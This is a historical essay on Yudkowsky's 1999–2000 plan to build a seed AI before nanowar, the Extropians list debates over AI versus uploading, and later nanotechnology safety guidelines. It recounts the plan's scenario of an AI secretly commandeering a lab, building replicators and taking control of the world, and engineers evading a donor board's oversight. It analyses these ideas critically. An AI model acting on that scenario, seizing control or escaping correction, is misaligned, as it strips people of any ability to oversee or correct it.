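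The argument is weakest on the probability of nanowar. Yudkowsky admitted that he found the descent into war hard to picture. He could find no account of the stages nanotechnology would go through, what each would make possible, or how long the software would take. He could imagine only in general terms how organizations would race to develop the military uses, blackmail or attack others once they had them, and fight off people inside and outside who tried to seize control. For the rest he relied on Gubrud's paper, an article on nanotechnology and the world system, and the Extropians' debate about nanowar. Gubrud had shown why deterrence might fail, but not that failure was close to certain, as Yudkowsky needed it to be to eliminate the third kind of future.

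### From a programming language to a seed AI

Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to build. He wanted to develop AI the way the Web had developed, with a small group designing the core and the rest of the world supplying the content. The core would be open source, like Linux, so anyone could read, use and improve the code. He argued that brilliant ideas use up a closed project's resources but attract more programmers to an open one.

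The first product would be Flare, a programming language in which programs and data are stored in XML, a general format for labelled text. Programmers and other programs could attach notes to any piece of Flare code explaining what it does and why. The second would be Aicore, a framework for AI built from "domdules", short for domain modules. Each domdule would cover one subject, such as cash flow or chess, and let the AI represent things in that subject, notice simple facts about them, understand how those facts bear on its goals, and invent designs that achieve a goal. The framework would supply the general reasoning.

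The most important domdule would handle computer code. People have a part of the brain devoted to vision but none devoted to programming, and Yudkowsky compared a human programmer to a blind painter who works pixel by pixel. An AI with a "codic cortex" could find bugs and take over routine work. He chose this application because companies would pay for it, and he believed information technology made up half of US capital spending. The application would also sustain demand for faster computers and lead towards an AI that understands its own program.

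From there, the plan runs as follows:

1. Companies adopt Aicore, and an industry grows up around it. Users write new domdules, and their AIs share what they have learned in a common pool.
2. The AIs learn to translate any program into Flare and back into fast machine code. They can then read and optimise all of their own code.
3. Aicore learns to connect its domdules without human help, and begins to redesign itself.
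4. A central research team uses the result to build Elisson, which can improve itself creatively as well as make itself faster.
5. Elisson passes human intelligence on a rented supercomputer.

Yudkowsky allowed six months to a year for the first open release of Flare and, once he had handed that project over, two to three years for an Aicore that did "something cool". He did not expect many users within four years, and admitted that this made his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic". The remaining steps would have to take six years. When he wrote this, he had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design, and he called Aicore One "simply an idea".

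A nonprofit, the Singularity Institute, would coordinate the work. He ruled out a company because most start-ups fail, and because by the time one went public and could turn to the real project, "the planet will probably have fried". He also expected investors to insist on secret code, which would leave the project with ten paid programmers instead of one paid programmer and a thousand volunteers. Patents were another problem because they lasted twenty years. If somebody patented an algorithm essential to any mind, he expected the war to come before the patent expired. He proposed a licence requiring anyone who patented an idea built on Aicore to let open-source projects use it.

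Yudkowsky wanted $100,000 to start, which would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for himself to work on Aicore. With around $10 million, the Institute could hire whole teams and run conventions. He thought it might "beat the nanowar deadline" only with $100 million to $1 billion, and he hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would supply the money beyond the first $100,000.

He wanted the public to hear as little as possible about the project, at least at first. The easiest path required rich supporters, willing programmers, "no interference from politicians" and no television programmes about the Singularity, but he doubted that it was available. If legislators obstructed the project, it could move to Australia or China. If they banned AI, programmers could work underground, contributing anonymously through encrypted messages. He also saw danger in the AI industry he proposed.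 AI in every program might be "nearly as bad as nanotechnology", and large productivity gains could put many people out of work, so he wanted to speed up stabilising uses such as AI teachers.

In the last step, the AI was supposed to prevent the war by building nanotechnology first. In *>H: The next 100 months*, Yudkowsky (1999) gave his hoped-for timetable for 8 January 2008. At nine in the morning, the seed AI begins to rewrite itself, using the spare capacity of the world's computers. At ten it takes over a small laboratory in the Institute's basement and uses it to make an assembler. At eleven the assembler is copying itself throughout the atmosphere, and at two in the afternoon the Singularity occurs everywhere, with "no time to panic".

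This is far faster than anything his sources supported. Even if assemblers copied themselves every fifteen minutes, the rate Gubrud supposed for mature replicators, one made at ten o'clock would have become only 65,536 by two, still too small to see all together. In the plan itself, Yudkowsky was a little more cautious, allowing anything from a couple of hours to a couple of weeks for full nanotechnology. He had given up the idea of running the AI across the Internet because such a public project would invite regulation. The basement would need a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins. The assemblers would multiply in secret until there were enough "tiny guardians" to disable nuclear weapons and stop riots. He noted that he was no expert on nanotechnology and "could be totally off base".

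The plan depended on a hard takeoff. Yudkowsky expected one because he thought an AI near the human level would be good enough at programming to improve itself sharply. If the AI stalled at that level, he thought the Institute would have to announce it to the public and hope for the best.

### If nanotechnology came first

By the time he finished the plan, Yudkowsky feared that the deadline might be closer to 2005 than to 2010, which he called "damned tenuous". He therefore included a fallback that aimed first to keep the species alive, even if most people died. As long as some intelligent life survived in the solar system, he reasoned, somebody would eventually write an AI.

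The survivors would live on space stations, which had to be out of the line of fire, support their inhabitants indefinitely and let them multiply into a viable society. Yudkowsky proposed to prepare the designs early, by Drexler's method of design-ahead, so that builders could launch the stations soon after the first assemblers worked. The timing is awkward, since building the stations would require nanotechnology, but they would have to be finished before anyone turned it into weapons. He had seen the difficulty the year before. When den Otter suggested fleeing to Mars, Yudkowsky put the chance of success at "effectively zero" and said the most one could hope for was an orbiting colony that supported itself with nanotechnology.

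Yudkowsky thought the most effective preparation was to design a brute-force seed AI in advance, ready to run on the first nanocomputer. He expected nanocomputers to be among the first products of nanotechnology, and hoped to buy one on the open market or get one from sympathisers at Zyvex. The dangerous period would then last only for the time between the first assembler and the first nanocomputer, or slightly longer. But nobody could debug the program on a nanocomputer before one existed, so this fallback did not answer his own objection of January 1999 that debugging such a program would take too long.

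If the program failed, the next resort was emergency brain enhancement. Doctors would attach molecular devices to individual neurons to change or extend what the brain could do, in the hope of producing someone able to write the seed AI or to rescue humanity in some other way. Yudkowsky pointed out that machines safe inside a living body are much harder to make than weapons for use in the open air, so the weapons would probably exist first. The patients would have to rely on designs prepared in advance, trust whoever controlled the technology, or accept a lot of risk.

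Yudkowsky made two smaller proposals that could start at once. The first was for people to watch images of their own brain activity while they thought, and perhaps learn to notice when they were rationalising. If this made some of them reliably hard to corrupt, a desperate government might hand nanotechnology over to them, though he considered this a "fringe probability". The second was an "Australian Backup Initiative", in case the mere prospect of nanotechnology set off a nuclear war. He thought Australia might survive and that civilisation would be set back ten to fifty years, after which the race would begin again. The initiative would preserve what people knew about AI, so that AI would have a better start in the second race.

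### The AI's goals

The plan ends by giving an AI control of the world, but it contains very little about that AI's goals. Yudkowsky required a simple provisional goal system in the second version of Aicore because the AIs in the shared pool might start to improve themselves. The third version was to have a "safe" goal system with nearly all the precautions a real AI ought to have, but the main text does not list them. Elisson's programmers would give it the goal of "better thinking", by which Yudkowsky meant getting better at representing, predicting and manipulating reality. An AI could pursue that goal successfully without any regard for people.

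He gave more thought to preventing other people from interfering with the AI's goals. His "nightmare scenario" was a board of wealthy donors who lost their nerve when the seed AI was ready to run, or who demanded "unworkable Asimov Laws", after the rules that protect people from robots in Isaac Asimov's stories. He first answered the question of who should decide how to program the last AI with "Well, me, of course," then said more generally that it should be whoever knew the most about the AI. He thought such a person would be unlikely to do anything "blatantly suicidal", and that was enough for him. He wanted the engineers to treat the choice as an engineering question, because he expected politics to make it worse. If the board interfered, the engineers could take the open code and found another institute. The plan had no comparable safeguard against the engineers' own mistakes.

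Yudkowsky's later essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* explains why this had not worried him more. By his account, he had believed since about 1997 that if life has no meaning, every outcome is worth zero, so that possibility has no bearing on which action to choose. People could therefore act as if life has a meaning, and since they had failed to discover what it is, they should build a superintelligence to find out. He thought any mind that worked out what it should do would do it. If the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right, and nobody would have grounds for complaint in either case.

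The cancelling step is valid as arithmetic, but it leaves open the case in which human lives have value and the machine pursues something that has none. The argument excludes that case only by assuming that whatever reasoning would move any mind to act is what people mean by "right". In the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he had not even thought to state this assumption. He added that he had been good at refuting other people's positions but had never applied that skill to his own.

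Yudkowsky's messages from the time partly support this. In March 1999 he wrote that with enough superintelligence he and a fellow subscriber would have reached "the same truth no matter what ideas we started out with". In 2004 he recalled having been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences. But in 1999 he also called humanity's fate a coin toss, and in January 2000 he told den Otter that a 50 per cent chance of extinction by AI was "good enough for me!" These views were compatible because he was confident that the AI would be moral but did not assume that doing the right thing would include keeping people alive.

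He also had an argument for hurrying that did not depend on the AI being moral. Yudkowsky told den Otter that "almost regardless of the relative probability of AI hostility and AI benevolence", his best chance was to build a Power as fast as possible. Appendix A shows when this is true. Suppose that a Singularity turns out well with probability *q*, and that every world that avoids destruction eventually reaches one. The value of each action is then its chance of reaching a Singularity multiplied by *q*. Since *q* is the same for every action, it does not affect which is best, and the case for haste is the same whether the chance of a good AI is 10 per cent or 90 per cent.

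The reasoning fails if more time or care would make a good outcome more likely. If a few years' work on the AI's goals raised *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, the delay would be worth it even if it reduced the chance of reaching a Singularity by a third. As long as Yudkowsky believed a superintelligence would find the truth from any starting point, he had little reason to think such work could help. His mistake about morality therefore supported his hurry as well as his neglect of the AI's goals. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he wrote that the hurry had also contributed to the mistake. With nanoweapons on the way, he had felt obliged to go ahead with the best ideas he had, without stopping to find out whether they were good enough.

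### What the Institute dropped

After the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000, Yudkowsky added a note at the head of the plan saying that much of it was obsolete and that the AI industry might turn out to be unnecessary. The Institute did not intend to develop its AI as open source. A private research team would build the seed AI in three stages, replacing the whole sequence of languages, compilers and commercial products. Abandoning open source also removed the engineers' protection against the board, since they could no longer count on leaving with code that anyone was free to use.

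He attributed the changes to a better understanding of seed AI, which he had set out in a second version of *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He now believed that building one might take fewer resources than he had thought. If it proved harder than expected, the Institute could still return to the old strategy.

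## 1999 and 2000: Objections to putting AI first

On 22 July 1999, den Otter told the Extropians list that Yudkowsky's approach was "reckless to the point of being suicidal". He argued that a superintelligence might prefer to use people's atoms for something else, and he did not want to stake his life on its kindness. He proposed that transhumanists concentrate on uploading and, once it worked, upload everyone in the project at the same moment. Yudkowsky replied that he had used almost the same words about attempts to slow the Singularity, and the two were still arguing eight months later.

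In this debate Yudkowsky put the arrival of nanotechnology at 2015, AI at 2020, and uploading at 2040, or 2060 for ordinary people. He concluded that den Otter would have to hold off nanowar for 45 years, AI for 40, and dictators seeking to upload themselves for 20. Den Otter replied that he needed to hold off nanowar for only 25 years and AI for 20, because he cared only about the first wave of uploads. He advised anyone serious about survival to get rich enough to join it. He added that, by the same dates, the five years between nanotechnology and Yudkowsky's AI were "ample time to wipe out civilization".

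### Which weapon is worse

Den Otter's main argument was that nanotechnology left more room for error than AI. He expected some people to survive a nanowar but nobody to survive a malevolent AI. People could run from molecular machines, hide from them, and perhaps fight them. To den Otter, nanotechnology was "just stupid goo" that would attack whatever it touched, so a defender might surround a base with inactive machines that looked like the enemy's. He thought that if countries began firing nuclear weapons, a simple bunker somewhere remote, such as Australia, could protect people until they had made a spacecraft. He believed a superintelligence would get around each defence as fast as people put it up. He also saw the world's more than fifty years without a nuclear war as a good precedent.

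Yudkowsky did not accept the precedent. Only two countries had enough nuclear weapons to damage the planet, and they had built them slowly, so either could always answer an attack in kind. With mature nanotechnology, one person in a laboratory could have a full arsenal within hours of developing the basic unit. He saw little difference between a weapon "vaporizing the Earth and just toasting it to charcoal". The difference that mattered to him was that an AI "can have a conscience". Den Otter answered that an AI would have a will, but not necessarily a conscience.

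Yudkowsky was talking about the chance of a good result, which he put at 50 per cent, and den Otter about how bad the bad result would be. Suppose the world has a 70 per cent chance of nanowar if nobody builds an AI, and a 50 per cent chance of a hostile AI if somebody does. If every nanowar kills everyone, building the AI is safer. If more than two nanowars in seven would leave survivors who could rebuild, building it is riskier. Den Otter's objection therefore seriously weakens the case for AI unless nanowar almost always kills everyone. Yudkowsky's best reply was that nobody could avoid the risk of AI by waiting, because stopping him would only delay AI by a few years.

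Yudkowsky also made a simpler calculation for den Otter personally. He put den Otter's chance of being among the first six people to upload at 1 per cent, on extremely optimistic assumptions, and the chance that AIs would be benevolent at 10 per cent, on extremely pessimistic ones. He concluded that working on AI was ten times better. Den Otter asked who would get into a machine that killed its occupant 90 per cent of the time. He also saw no reason to limit the first uploads to six people. With 6,000 places and so few others interested, he argued, a serious transhumanist would have a better chance than 1 per cent, and participants might have up to 50 per cent.

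Neither figure for AI included the chance of finishing it in time. On 1 August, Yudkowsky wrote that having to build a 2020 technology before a 2015 one was pushing his chance of success "into the 30s". If half of all superintelligences are benevolent, that makes the chance of a good outcome between 15 and 20 per cent. Paul Hughes, who also preferred enhancing people to building AI, asked why anyone should expect benevolence. He also asked why volunteers could not develop nanotechnology as an open-source project, if that was such a good way to develop AI.

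Den Otter did not see why he should trust an AI more than himself. He argued that human programmers would make mistakes, and that a mistake could grow as the program rewrote itself. Yudkowsky thought this danger was greater for an uploaded person, because the human brain had not evolved to have its architecture changed. Den Otter had proposed tests, first on animals and then on volunteers such as keen gamers. After that, an upload could try each change on a slowed-down copy of himself.

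Yudkowsky's strongest objection was that by the time one supercomputer could run 6,000 uploaded people, Lenat could simply rerun Eurisko and get a superintelligence. Anyone who shares den Otter's distrust of AI still has to answer this, since careless programmers could also use the computers that make mass uploading possible. Yudkowsky had a weaker answer when den Otter asked how he could be sure he was right this time, given that he had already changed his mind radically about what a superintelligence would do.

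### The timetable after the first assembler

On 5 August den Otter noticed a contradiction: Yudkowsky expected engineers to develop nearly everything Drexler had described within a year of the first assembler, yet put uploading twenty-five years after it. Den Otter thought that if nanotechnology was that powerful, uploading might be possible by 2020, the same year as AI. He had also looked up the Merkle article Yudkowsky cited for the 2040 date. The article did not take nanotechnology into account, and he could not find the estimate in it.

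Yudkowsky conceded both points the same day. On rereading, he found that Merkle had described how to get a wiring diagram of the brain, which was not uploading, and he could not say where he had seen the 2040 date. He still used 2040 in *The Plan to Singularity* five months later.

To replace the twenty-five-year gap, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, started a second clock at the first assembler:

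| Time after the first assembler | What becomes possible |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Military "attack goo" |
| 6 months | Spacecraft |
| 1 year | Active shields against grey goo |
| 2 years | A working lunar colony |
| 4 years | Uploading |
| 6 years | Uploading at the local supermarket, without harm to the brain |
| Never | Shields against military goo |

In this order, the weapons come before every way of surviving them. People who wanted to leave would wait three months for a ship and another eighteen months for a colony to live in. Those who stayed would get a shield nine months after the weapons appeared, but it would stop only accidents. Anyone who hoped to upload would first have to survive three years and nine months in which attackers had molecular weapons and nobody had a defence against them.

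Yudkowsky also doubted that the assembler's owners would use it to build colonies. He predicted that if Zyvex succeeded, the US government would confiscate the technology, unless the company kept it secret until it could fight the government and win. With the technology in hand, the government might conquer the world or keep the technology secret. If the secret got out, another country might launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. He expected either a dictatorship or a nanowar, and wrote that he did not see "where the lunar colonies would come from".

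Yudkowsky didn't explain how he got any of the intervals, and they support putting AI first less strongly than he seems to have thought. Uploading four years after 2015 would arrive in 2019, a year before an AI that kept to its 2020 date. Den Otter was right that nanotechnology would close the gap. Yudkowsky's case survived because programmers might finish an AI before the first assembler was built, whereas uploading would have to wait for the assembler or for 2040. An AI that wasn't finished by then would face the same dangerous years as the uploaders, though nanocomputers might shorten its wait.

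Den Otter had also warned that the military might build the first AI and "stuff the thing into a cruise missile". Yudkowsky admitted that he might not worry enough about such misuse. He had criticised Zyvex for being naive about weapons, and said that perhaps he was being "just as stupid" himself. He also suggested that any technology capable of saving the world might be capable of blowing it up two years earlier. He hoped for a hard takeoff, or "sharp snap", in which the early versions would be too limited to be a major threat, the late ones too intelligent for anyone to control, and the ones in between too short-lived to matter. Generals would then be unable to use the AI as a weapon, but nobody would be able to correct it either, which was what den Otter feared most.

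### Sabotage and conquest

Yudkowsky believed that nanotechnology would blow up the world, and said he would not "lift the smallest finger against it". Den Otter thought this made no sense, because the race was too important for good sportsmanship. He had earlier remarked, with a winking face, that it would not be hard to stop Yudkowsky from writing an AI.

Yudkowsky thought it might be too important to do without. If he assassinated his own role model, he would lose everyone who might have helped him and remove the one person wary and influential enough to keep a bad situation from getting worse. He would also invite attacks on AI researchers. Above all, he could stop only the people he could influence, who were "probably the best of all evils", and others would then build nanotechnology. He also objected to delaying AI for the sake of uploading, because he thought delay would mainly make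 nanowar more likely, a reason he later gave in the plan.

By September, in his reply to Yudkowsky's "Principle of Nonsuppression", den Otter was arguing that mutual sabotage would probably kill everyone, but that letting the AI project go ahead probably would too. He suggested persuading individual scientists to give up dangerous research, as some of the builders of the atomic bomb later wished they had. He added that governments had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and that everyone might otherwise be dead by now.

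Yudkowsky agreed about the spread of weapons but not about research. Once Zyvex had nanotechnology, he would be "fully in favor of their immediately conquering the world" so that nobody else could get it. He thought the United States should have done the same with the atomic bomb. He had taken a similar position in 1997, when he wrote that a single group should hold the technology if a first strike was likely enough to succeed.

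Den Otter replied that in 1945 the Americans had used up their bombs on Japan and faced a huge, experienced Soviet army. If they had won, he argued, they would have had to govern a world that hated them, and would sooner or later have used nuclear weapons on local revolts. Yudkowsky himself doubted that Zyvex had the resources to program enough molecular machinery. Den Otter thought the company could succeed only by using its assemblers to build an AI, in which case the AI would be the conqueror.

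### Molecular computers or assemblers

On 4 August, during this quarrel, Robert Bradbury argued that neither Yudkowsky nor den Otter could choose whether superintelligence or nanotechnology came first. Yudkowsky wanted to create a superintelligence before nanotechnology destroyed everything, but Bradbury thought the superintelligence would be built using nanotechnology. He said that building one without assemblers would take most of the silicon in Venus and a very long time, whereas assemblers would produce hardware with 10²⁵ times the capacity of a brain within weeks or months, starting from nothing.

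The outcome would then depend on which of two inventions came first. If engineers built a diamond-like assembler first, its owners could quickly turn much of the solar system into computers, and superintelligence would come before uploading. If chemists first learned to make self-assembling molecular computers, those computers could run an uploaded mind, but there would be no easy way to turn planets into computers, so uploading would come first.

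If Bradbury was right, Yudkowsky's plan could not work, because no AI could arrive before the assembler. But Bradbury meant a certain quantity of hardware by "superintelligence", while Yudkowsky meant a program that might start on one supercomputer. Bradbury's rule also leaves out what programmers would do with molecular computers. Leitl (1999), in *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, thought they could breed a superhuman AI on such machines much more easily than anyone could make an upload. An upload would require either slicing and scanning a preserved brain or putting between a million and a billion tiny machines inside a living one. An AI would find uploading trivial, he wrote, but would probably have no interest in "doing our housework".

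Leitl was answering Clark (1999). In *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, Clark expected uploading soon after nanotechnology and did not mind which technology started the Singularity ("Either would do").

### When AI first would make sense

In March 2000 den Otter explained when he would agree with Yudkowsky. If nanotechnology was fairly easy, if it quickly became dangerous and uncontrollable, and if strong AI was much easier than upgrading human beings, then AI made sense "as a last desperate effort of a dying race". Yudkowsky replied that this was the situation.

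Yudkowsky and den Otter now agreed more closely on the odds for AI than for uploading. Yudkowsky gave AI a chance of between 10 and 70 per cent, and den Otter accepted the range as reasonable, if somewhat optimistic. Yudkowsky gave an upload a chance of at most 0.1 per cent because he thought uploads would fight until one was left. Den Otter thought they would deter one another as nuclear powers do, and said he would rather fight a thousand equals than one vastly superior mind.

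Yudkowsky allowed a 20 to 40 per cent chance that such a standoff would be stable once it existed, but he did not think anyone could reach it. He argued that the first upload to rewrite its own code would leave the others behind and see at once that it had to write a "Sysop", his name for a superintelligence that would protect people while running as unobtrusively as a computer's operating system. Den Otter wanted mindless Sysops that answered only to him. Yudkowsky replied that anyone able to build one of those safely could also build one that protected everybody. His argument is a good reason not to treat uploading as a way around the problem of making a safe AI, though it does not show that people can solve that problem.

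### "No nanotech before AI"

Four months later, list members unintentionally returned to den Otter's conditions. Fabulich (2000), in *No nanotech before AI*, challenged the assumption that nanotechnology would be easy. Builders already had cranes and computer-controlled tools, he wrote, but they could not deliver steel and concrete to a site and have robots build a skyscraper from the blueprints, and robots could not build other robots. Engineers would face the same limits with atoms when the first assembler arrived. The prospect of a machine that could copy any object might attract more money, but the problem was so hard that engineers might not solve it this century, and he expected progress to be no faster than in robotics.

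A superhuman AI could solve it. Fabulich therefore thought that nanotechnology needed AI and that uploading needed nanotechnology, so nobody could reach immortality without AI: "you have to use AI to cross the finish line". He did not say what this meant for Yudkowsky's hurry, but it removes the reason for hurrying. If nanotechnological weapons cannot come before AI, programmers do not have to finish before a war fought with them and can take as long as they need over the AI's goals. They would also have more reason to take that time, since Fabulich advised anyone who gave a superhuman AI nanotechnology to get in a rocket and hope that the AI was friendly.

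Yudkowsky conceded a good deal in his reply. He wrote that teams of "nanoengineers" might have to assemble anything more complicated than plain diamond by hand, watching for errors. The first materials might cost thousands or millions of dollars a gram, and if prices fell tenfold each year, they would take six to nine years to reach a dollar a kilogram. A year earlier he had expected almost all of Drexler's designs to follow within a year of the first assembler. He now thought the change would affect the economy gradually, and that this was "probably good". Robin Hanson told him that many researchers around the National Science Foundation already held this view.

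Hand assembly makes it hard to believe that attack goo would exist three months after the first assembler. Yudkowsky still worried about military use, but he assumed an attacker would need only diamond for fighter jets and, later, machinery for separating isotopes. He also worried that governments might classify nanocomputers as military equipment. If they did, the Singularity Institute could not buy one, and his fallback of running a brute-force AI on the first nanocomputer would fail. The outlook was much worse if nanotechnology arrived within five years, before anyone had written that program.

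Bradbury agreed that a lack of designs would hold nanotechnology back. If the first diamond assemblers came in 2010, the engineers who would use them were just entering high school, and few were planning such a career. But he did not see why diamond jets mattered. The United States already had the best fighters and seldom used them, he wrote, and an opponent could make diamond missiles to shoot them down. A country that could separate isotopes would still have to get raw uranium past inspectors and satellites. He put other countries two to ten years behind the United States and asked Yudkowsky to show why that would change.

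These are good answers to the claim that diamond alone would upset the balance of power. They are weaker when a determined government already has uranium, and the American lead reassures only people who trust the United States with it. Bradbury expected large companies to show prototype molecular computers, built without assemblers, within three to eight years, and thought governments were unlikely to classify them. By his rule of the previous August, that would put uploading ahead of superintelligence.

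Hanson supported Fabulich with a rough calculation. Manufacturing was about 17 per cent of the US economy, and physical capital earned perhaps 20 per cent of income, so the machines used in manufacturing accounted for about 3.5 per cent. Hanson reckoned that if nanotechnology made those machines free, the gain would equal one year's growth, and that cheap labour from AI or uploads would matter far more. Clark wanted to count farming, transport, construction and most repair work as well. Hanson replied that Clark's "Nanotechnology" was Santa Claus, while his own "nanotech" was a factory with atomic precision that people would still have to learn to use. But Hanson's figure measures only economic output, and a weapon can upset the military balance without adding much to the economy.

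Clark also attacked the comparison with skyscrapers. A worker on an assembly line handles thousands of kinds of fragile parts, no two exactly alike. An assembler would use about twenty kinds of atoms. It could not damage them, and atoms of the same kind are identical. It could make a rod 27 or 28 atoms long but never anything in between. Another subscriber agreed that with perfect parts and placement, a machine could build by rote.

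Fabulich answered that Drexler, to keep the problem manageable, had designed his machines with levers, struts and bearings rather than atom by atom, and that these parts can break. He also argued that if uniform parts were the answer, robots should already be putting up buildings from steel beams that varied by only 1 per cent. Clark had the better case about assembly, but he had already granted Hanson that designing a complex machine without AI would stay as hard as ever, which was almost all Fabulich needed for his argument.

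Bradbury (2000), in *No AI for Nano/No Nano for copyloads*, thought both sides were using "AI" too loosely. Nanotechnology needed a large library of tested molecular parts, a language for describing designs, and software to check them, much like the tools of the chip industry. None of this required a thinking machine, so nanotechnology could come before AI. But the chip industry had taken a long time to develop its tools, and Bradbury did not expect nanotechnology's to come quickly without a breakthrough in writing software. The deadline therefore remained, but it was probably further away. Building the library could bring it closer again, because engineers could move "pretty fast" once the parts were ready. Drexler had recommended designing ahead to prepare defences, but the same work would also shorten the wait for weapons.

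Den Otter's last condition was that AI be much easier than upgrading people. Hanson disagreed. He called AI "a vastly harder problem" than uploading and, in an exchange with Billy Brown, said it was very unlikely to come first. Brown expected basic nanotechnology between 2010 and 2030 and brain simulation between 2030 and 2050. Hanson thought somebody could make a single upload for less than $1 billion well before advanced nanotechnology, and would do so because copies of one skilled worker could earn so much. He thought that by the time millions could afford to upload, copies of the first few dozen people uploaded might have filled nearly every job. He conceded that a powerful enough AI might fill them sooner.

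Bradbury estimated the storage needed for such a scan. He assumed 60 billion neurons with a thousand connections each, and 84 bits to record each connection. He calculated a total of five terabytes and expected it to fit on one disk drive by 2007, but his figures come to about 630 terabytes. If disk capacity doubled every year, as he assumed, one drive could hold that much by about 2014. Bradbury called the result of the scan a "copyload", because the scanner would destroy the brain and leave only a copy. He preferred a gradual transfer over many years, which would need advanced medical nanotechnology or something close to it. Den Otter also preferred a gradual transfer, and had told Yudkowsky the summer before that uploading by scan was "utterly useless from the individual's point of view".

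## 2000 to 2006: Proposals for safe molecular manufacturing

In April 2000, a few weeks after den Otter and Yudkowsky had compared their odds, *Wired* magazine published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy argued that some technologies were too dangerous for anyone to develop, and his article reached far more people than the mailing lists did. Dixon (2000), in the newspaper column *Manifest Technology*, summarised Joy's warning that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species.

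Joy worried most about things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but he thought a small group might one day make a self-copying machine or organism with little more than the right knowledge. He proposed relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the search for the knowledge behind them. He cited the precedent of biological weapons, which the United States gave up in 1969 and many other countries later renounced by treaty. He also rejected active shields, because a shield might malfunction and attack the life it was supposed to protect, as the immune system does in an autoimmune disease.

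Hughes (2007) writes in *Global Technology Regulation and Potentially Apocalyptic Technological Threats* that the article introduced many watchdog groups to dangers that futurists had described for decades. One of these groups, the ETC Group, later called for a moratorium on all nanotechnological research.

### The 0.01 per cent

The Foresight Institute had already drafted a different answer. In February 1999 Drexler, Merkle, Peterson, Jacobstein and others had met in Monterey, California, to write safety guidelines for molecular manufacturing. The institute later recalled that they were still debating whether the guidelines were ready for wide publication when Joy's article appeared. They invited him to discuss the draft that May, and he suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Jacobstein added the idea to the next version as an insurance discount for organizations that certified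 their compliance.

That version, published in June 2000, contains the supporters' main argument against relinquishment. The Foresight Institute conceded that a completely effective ban might avoid the risks, but argued that a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective would leave the technology to the 0.01 per cent who ignored it. In the institute's *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Merkle added that democratic countries had to continue vigorous research, partly "to pre-empt secret development by undemocratic regimes". Drexler had made the same argument against a local ban in 1986. It is also the argument for developing nanotechnology responsibly before others develop it irresponsibly.

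*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) later reduced the argument to two premises: attempts to block the research will fail, and they will mostly slow the responsible groups that would have developed defences. Its historical example came from Glenn Reynolds, a law professor who had taken part in the Monterey workshop. Britain barred private experiments with explosives and rockets in 1875, and in the Second World War German missiles fell on London "rather than the other way around".

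The German missiles came from a huge military programme, and the British ban applied to private experimenters. The example therefore shows that a country can lose ground by discouraging amateurs, but not that a few people who evade a ban can succeed by themselves, which the 99.99 per cent argument requires. If an assembler is as hard to design as Billy Brown and Fabulich thought, one ten-thousandth of the world's effort would get nowhere for a very long time, and even a ban that some people evaded would delay assemblers by many years. The argument is much stronger if the evader is a large state, or if ordinary chemistry and computing have already solved most of the problems.

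The same objection applies to the guidelines, since anyone who would ignore a ban could ignore them too. The Institute proposed putting such people at a disadvantage where possible by restricting their access to designs, technology and markets. The participants could not agree to recommend any treaty. In *Promise and Peril*, another reply to Joy, Kurzweil (2000) also preferred ethical guidelines and oversight to relinquishment.

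### Replicators that cannot live outside

The most important rule in the guidelines was that artificial replicators "must not be capable of replication in a natural, uncontrolled environment". Designers could make a replicator depend on a fuel or "vitamin" not found in nature, so that an escaped machine would run out of it. They could use Merkle's broadcast architecture, in which replicators receive their instructions from outside. They could also make each device stop working on a set date, or route its control signals through the whole machine so that no part works once removed.

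Another rule was meant to keep replicators from evolving. When a bacterium miscopies a gene, its offspring often still function, and occasionally one functions better. Over many generations, selection can turn such errors into new abilities, such as surviving in a new environment. The guidelines therefore called for any replicator that carried its own blueprint to store it encrypted, in a code where one wrong symbol scrambles the entire decoded text. A copying error would then produce a machine with meaningless instructions rather than a working variant that selection could favor.

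Both rules address accidents, not deliberate misuse. An engineer who wants a replicator to survive outdoors can leave out the vitamin, and one who wants a new version can change the blueprint before encrypting it. To deter such engineers, the guidelines called for limiting development tools to people who had agreed to the rules and for requiring replicating systems to keep a record of what they had made.

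The Institute modeled its proposals on the rules that the US National Institutes of Health had issued for recombinant DNA in the 1970s. Private laboratories had continued to submit their experiments for review voluntarily. But biologists were already recombining DNA when they accepted those rules, so they could relax them as they learned which experiments were dangerous. In 2000 nobody could test safeguards such as vitamin dependence or encrypted blueprints, because no replicator existed.

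### How fast the biosphere could disappear

Robert Freitas, a research scientist at Zyvex, reviewed the guidelines. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) tried to calculate how quickly machines that feed on living matter could consume all of it, and whether anyone would notice in time. Yudkowsky, Bradbury and Merkle commented on drafts of the paper.

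Freitas began with the smallest machine he thought could do the job. It had two of Drexler's molecular arms and a simple computer, about 70 million atoms in all, with a mass of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. Each arm could make about a million placements a second, and he put the minimum time for a copy at about 100 seconds. The fastest bacteria need fifteen to twenty minutes. All life on Earth has a mass of about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms, of which 23 per cent is carbon, so there is enough carbon for about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines. If every part goes to work as soon as it is finished, growth is exponential:

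mass after time *t* = starting mass × e^(*t*/τ), where τ is the copying time

Growing from one machine to the final mass takes about 76 copying times, because the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two masses is about 76. At 100 seconds per copying time, that is 7,600 seconds, or a little over two hours.

Several things would slow the machines down. They would have to travel to reach their food, and Freitas thought that drifting or flying machines would move at about ten metres a second, so a swarm released in one place would need about a month to cover the globe. They would also run short of materials, because existing designs for molecular machinery used much more sulphur than living things contain. This could make copying up to 41 times slower. The delay in spreading would protect better against an accident than against an attack, because somebody who released machines at a million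 evenly spaced sites could cover the Earth in forty minutes.

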